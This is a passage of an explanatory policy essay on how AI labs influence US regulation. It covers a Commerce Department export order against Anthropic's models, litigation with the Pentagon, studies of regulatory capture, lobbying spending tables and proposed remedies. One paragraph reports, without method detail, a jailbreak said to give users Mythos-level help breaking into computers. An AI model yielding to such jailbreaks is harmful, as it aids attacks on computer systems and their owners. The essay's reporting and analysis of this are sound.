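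### Why the Commerce Department acted

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to put interim controls on new technologies that matter to national security. The other was a rule against exports with an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about diversion some factual basis. But that concern doesn't explain why the ban covered Canadians, and the firm knew of no precedent for a license requirement that applied regardless of country or purpose.

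Anthropic believed a jailbreak had prompted the order. Press reports said that an American company had told senior officials about a jailbreak, found by researchers, that gave users Mythos-level help with breaking into computers. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models had them too. A jailbreak would explain the speed of the order and why officials agreed to lift it in return for security promises. It would not explain the focus on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

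The choice of legal tool may explain that focus. No American law lets an official recall an AI model, and export law applies only to foreigners. Officials who wanted the models offline on a Friday evening may have used the quickest power they had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) makes the related point that without broader safety rules, Commerce may only be able to issue private orders to one company at a time.

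Some critics suspected a political motive, noting that Commerce had singled out Anthropic a few months after the Pentagon did and that the administration had until then been proud of leaving American models alone. Lin's August ruling made the suspicion more plausible, because she found that the president and the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. But she did not rule on Commerce's actions, and officials trying to punish the company would probably not have settled within 18 days.

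OpenAI's experience also counts against the political explanation, because the company was on much better terms with the White House and still had to limit a release. On June 26 it announced that it had shown GPT-5.6 to the government and, at the government's request, would offer the models first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had given to officials. Mayer Brown, which describes the announcement without naming OpenAI, quotes the company's view that this was a "short-term step" toward wider release within weeks. The difference was that officials made a request to OpenAI before its launch but gave Anthropic orders after its own.

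After the two cases, a lab could still refuse a review under the June 2 order, but it knew that Commerce might then restrict its model. By the end of the month the government had something close to the licensing power that Altman had asked Congress to create in 2023, without the published safety standards or independent auditors he had proposed. The legal basis for this power was also doubtful. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to make remote access subject to export controls, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that authority.

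### What lobbying, engineering and litigation each achieved

Heck got a meeting with the defense secretary, but the government blacklisted Anthropic three days later. A company with good access learns what an official wants and can sometimes soften a draft rule, but access gave Anthropic little to offer an official who wanted the one thing its founders would not give up. Its public advocacy may have made matters worse, because Amodei's essays and interviews were part of what angered the Pentagon.

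The same work later helped in court. Heck's account of the February meeting showed that Hegseth had said nothing about Claude being unsafe, and Amodei's polite emails undercut the idea that the company had bullied the military in private. Because the case centered on punishment for speech, Anthropic's long record of public statements about AI safety became part of its legal argument. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, industry groups such as TechNet, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. So did Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, four months before he joined OpenAI. The public record does not show whether Anthropic's policy staff recruited any of them.

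Technical evidence helped Anthropic more in both disputes than a policy team could have alone. It forced the government to abandon its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in wartime. In June the company probably needed engineers to show officials how it would find and fix jailbreaks, and Lutnick's terms concerned security. But other pressures also helped Anthropic. Customers were losing access to a leading American model, and The Next Web thought it unclear how much competition had influenced the decision.

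Lin blocked the ban 17 days after Anthropic sued but took 171 days to reach a final decision, and the Washington judges took 200 days. The export controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic also had more reason to sue the Pentagon than the Commerce Department, because it had already lost its relationship with the Pentagon, while the Commerce Department could let it start selling again at any time.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the export controls, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls within days of Mayer Brown's account of the case, before a judge could decide whether the department can treat using a chatbot as an export. Until a court or Congress settles that question, Commerce could send another lab the same kind of letter.

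## What studies and lobbying records show about the labs' influence

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is unusually well documented because it went to court. Most contact between labs and officials is much less well documented, so researchers rely on expert interviews, news reports, public comments on proposed rules, and lobbying filings. These sources cover many more contacts than any single case, but they don't show whether a contact changed a law.

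### Seventeen experts on how companies get their way

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public and results from industry influence. A law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it doesn't harm the public.

They listed 15 ways of exerting influence and interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society. The four that came up most often were these:

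| Kind of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials toward some problems and away from others, or supply the default standards and measurements |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby legislators, directly or through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Direct research agendas or promote particular researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what to tell officials and when |

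Interviews like these help explain how influence works, because people who watch policymaking closely can describe things that no register records. The interviews can't show how often it works. The gap between first and second place is two people, and the count shows only whether an expert raised a subject, not how much it mattered. None of the experts spoke for the companies. The interviews also took place before the industry's large super PAC launched in 2025, so experts would probably mention campaign money more often today.

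### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identifies 27 "capture mechanisms", including private meetings, hiring former officials, and playing down risks. The team drew up the list from earlier research on industries such as tobacco and from ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed news reports about AI regulation. They then looked for the mechanisms in 100 articles and found 249 instances in 89 of them.

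Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were a sample of Reuters coverage from around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles (about ten) but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles (about two). The Reuters sample is fairer, but it measures what reporters write about, and lobbying seldom makes the news because it is mostly routine and private.

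The two people who separately coded each article also disagreed often. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. For example, one coder thought a partnership between Mistral and a German defense start-up amounted to economic coercion of the government, and the other didn't. A different team might well have reached a total far from 249.

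The total is also not a count of captured policies. Apart from ways of shaping public debate, the most common category was evading the law, for example by ignoring copyright or privacy rules or stretching their meaning. Under Wei and colleagues' conditions, breaking copyright law involves capture only if officials then decline to enforce the law because of the company's influence. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much capture occurs or what it causes, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency goes further than their data.

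The findings on language are more useful. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Reuters articles contained an average of about two mechanisms in the first two periods and about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. A few months later, Altman asked the Senate for rules that would not slow companies down.

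### The evidence that companies give regulators

When an American agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually invites public comments. Some scholars fear that rich companies can win by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked whether comments from businesses contain more evidence than other comments.

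The researchers found 40 federal requests for comment on AI that had led to some government response, and collected 13,698 comments. Removing mass mailings and very short comments left 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and was right about four times in five when checked against hand-labeled comments.

Businesses cited less evidence than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one of the same length from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal citations to them.

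Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55 percent of these self-citations.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that companies flood AI regulators with studies, at least in public comments. It is less informative about the labs, because "business" here includes every kind of firm and a lab can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything. Regulators can't get that information elsewhere. Tran and colleagues call their results clear evidence that businesses advocate for their own positions, but they did not examine how commenters used their sources.

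They also couldn't test whether the comments had any effect, because many of the requests have not yet led to a rule. The earlier research they summarize is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited came with no change to the binding text. Companies that can meet with officials may not need to rely on written comments.

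### What the labs spend on lobbying

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Anthropic spent $280,000 and then $720,000 (*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025)). Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in 2025, putting it slightly ahead of OpenAI (Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026)). The table gives the figures in millions of dollars and includes the 2025 spending of three older companies for comparison.

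| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.7 | almost 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | at least 2 |
| Alphabet (Google) | – | – | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | usually over 3 |
| Meta | – | – | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Most of the figures for the older companies come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Raw Story and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* reported its totals for 2025, and Tech Oversight (2026) reported those for the first quarter of 2026. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) gave only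 the usual quarterly spending for Microsoft and Google.

The labs have been catching up quickly. Meta spent 22 times as much on lobbying as OpenAI in the first quarter of 2024, according to figures PYMNTS reported. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending about four times as much.

Small differences in these numbers don't mean much, because sources count lobbying spending differently. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put Alphabet at $5.3 million for the second quarter, while Axios put Google at $3.57 million. For the third quarter, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gave a combined total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but the three companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes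 the gap to Nvidia's use of a different legal definition of lobbying. That definition makes Nvidia harder to compare with the labs, but it doesn't explain why the totals differ. POGO may have added fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which companies are already supposed to include in their own totals.

The filings also don't show whether a company wanted a given rule to be stronger or weaker, even when they list specific topics. In the third quarter, Anthropic listed export controls, a children's online safety bill and a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity, and OpenAI listed copyright, security tests of frontier models and oversight of AI safety. Akin Gump gave less detail in 2023. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. Some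 of Anthropic's spending was defensive, since the company lobbied on Pentagon purchasing and export controls in the quarter when the Commerce Department took its models off the market.

Most of the political money no longer goes to lobbying. Anthropic spent about $9.7 million on federal lobbying from 2023 through September 2026, less than half of the $20 million it gave to Public First Action in a single donation. OpenAI spent about $8.7 million on lobbying over the same period, while Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The lobbying register doesn't include either gift.

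### A quarter of Washington's lobbyists

In *Generative Influence* (2026), Tanglis and O'Grady of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen counted everyone who reported lobbying the federal government on AI, including on data centers and self-driving vehicles.

| Year | Organizations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 17% |
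| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 26% |

Businesses and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbying jobs in 2025, with each lobbyist counted once per client. OpenSecrets, which uses a narrower definition, found 774 organizations lobbying that year (reported in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*), up from 458 in 2023.

Very little of this growth comes from frontier labs. The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI even once, and Lockheed Martin mentioned it in the same item as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. Intuit, which makes tax software, had more AI lobbyists than Amazon. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists for OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of them worked on AI, they would equal only about 9 percent of the 2025 total.

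Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. Oprysko reports that this was a 36 percent rise on a year earlier, which implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025. The Bloomberg Government article gives a lower figure, $37.2 million, for the end of 2025 and calls it a record, so the two analyses probably counted different things.

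Tanglis and O'Grady say that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their evidence is that lobbying grew while Congress passed no major AI law, but Congress passes few major laws on anything. The industry also failed to get what it most wanted from Congress in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump then attempted much the same thing by executive order. Money couldn't push a law through Congress, but a company that wants no law needs much less help because most bills die anyway, so it is very hard to distinguish successful lobbying against a bill from ordinary deadlock.

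### Why officials need the labs

The arguments for and against contact between labs and officials both rest on the fact that the labs know things about their models that officials don't. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise they lack. But officials who learn about AI from the labs also tend to adopt the labs' views of it.

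A government with its own testers, as Britain has, can check a lab's claims about its model, but testers can't help with subjects that nobody raises. If the people an official meets talk mostly about pathogens and competition with China, the official may never consider copyright or working conditions, even if everything those people say is true. The interviews fit this distinction between control over information and agenda-setting, since 15 of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting and only 9 mentioned control over information, though the sample is too small to prove much.

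Labs don't set the agenda alone, and they often work against each other. IBM argued against OpenAI's licensing proposal before the same senators, and Anthropic publicly attacked the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI backed. An official who hears from both sides depends somewhat less on either one's view of the problem.

That protection is weakest where the labs want the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI both train on enormous amounts of text and have lobbied on copyright, so neither has much reason to tell a senator what is wrong with the other's position. Authors and publishers can criticize those positions, but they don't know how the models use their work. Officials should probably be most careful on subjects where all the labs agree.

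### Weak rules and rules that shut out rivals

Companies can capture policy in two nearly opposite ways. They can get rules that are too weak to protect the public, or no rules at all, which helps the whole industry, or the leading companies can get strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The economist George Stigler described the second kind in 1971, and most people in AI mean that kind when they say "capture". David Sacks accused Anthropic of it, and critics of Altman's licensing proposal feared it.

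The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about weak or missing rules, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. Wei and colleagues also question whether some public accusations of capture are sincere. A company or investor that opposes all regulation benefits when people believe that every strict rule is a plot by its larger competitors.

The laws so far look more like the first kind. The California, New York and Illinois laws exempt small developers from their main duties, so they can do little to keep start-ups out, and they let the large labs decide what goes into their own safety plans.

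New York is the best American candidate for regulatory capture, because the industry heavily influenced the talks in which Governor Hochul got the bill weakened. That influence comes close to meeting Wei and colleagues' condition. It is harder to say whether the public was worse off. Hochul could reply that matching California's law was better than having two sets of rules, and the stricter bill might have faced a court challenge or driven some companies away. In the EU case, influence is the harder part to establish, because OpenAI's requests are on record but other companies and governments were making some of the same ones.

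Some measures could lead to both kinds of capture. The standards organization that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could write rules that are easy for its founders to meet and expensive for everyone else. OpenAI's third-quarter filing listed antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The labs have a good reason to want this, because a lab that finds a dangerous jailbreak should be able to warn the others without fear of a lawsuit. But antitrust law is one of the main things that stop leading companies from agreeing on terms that hurt newcomers, so Congress would have to word the protection narrowly.

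### What might limit undue influence

The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. A stricter law helps if the current one is too weak, but makes matters worse if the problem is that small companies can't compete. The more promising proposals make officials less dependent on the labs, which helps in either case.

Wei and colleagues suggest reporting and monitoring requirements so that regulators can verify what companies tell them. A lab that must report every serious incident can't disclose only the ones that make it look good. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, but exempting those below a revenue threshold solves most of that problem. Reporting requirements won't end the labs' influence over the agenda, though, because the law has to specify in advance what companies must report, and the labs will have views about that too.

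Governments also need people who can understand the reports. Wei and colleagues recommend better pay and training for regulators, and stronger conflict-of-interest reviews for people who move between government and industry. These goals are in tension because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked at a lab, as several of Britain's testers had.

Disclosing more about lobbying would take little effort, but the public has learned very little from dollar totals. Requiring companies to publish any wording they propose for a law would help far more. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's requests with the EU's AI Act only because a journalist obtained the company's white paper. Companies would probably respond by making more of their suggestions aloud, so the rule would need to cover meetings as well.

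Agenda-setting is the hardest problem to solve. Wei and colleagues want people outside industry to have more access to policymaking, particularly before officials have defined the problem. Money is part of the difficulty. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund spent $50,000 on lobbying in 2025, less than Microsoft spends in two days. But the Leadership Conference on Civil & Human Rights spent $1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI spent in 2024. These totals cover all subjects, not just AI. Civil society groups also seem to make good use of the channels open to them, judging by the number of sources they cite in public comments, but agencies have usually chosen their questions by the time they ask for comments.

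Birhane and colleagues go further. They draw on tobacco control, where campaigners have called for binding rules on how officials deal with the industry, and recommend independent audits, investigative journalism and public campaigns. As an example of successful campaigning, they cite the pressure that led the US government to change its position on waiving patent rules for COVID-19 products in 2021. Rules on declaring contacts and conflicts of interest would transfer easily to AI, but keeping companies at a distance would be harder. A health ministry can cut smoking without visiting a cigarette factory, but officials who want to know what an unreleased model can do have to deal with the lab that built it.

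There is little evidence yet on how well any of these measures would work for AI. Tran and colleagues' collection of comments could eventually provide some, because as agencies turn more of those 40 requests into final rules, researchers can compare what each company asked for with what the government adopted, and check whether officials would have heard the same request from someone else.
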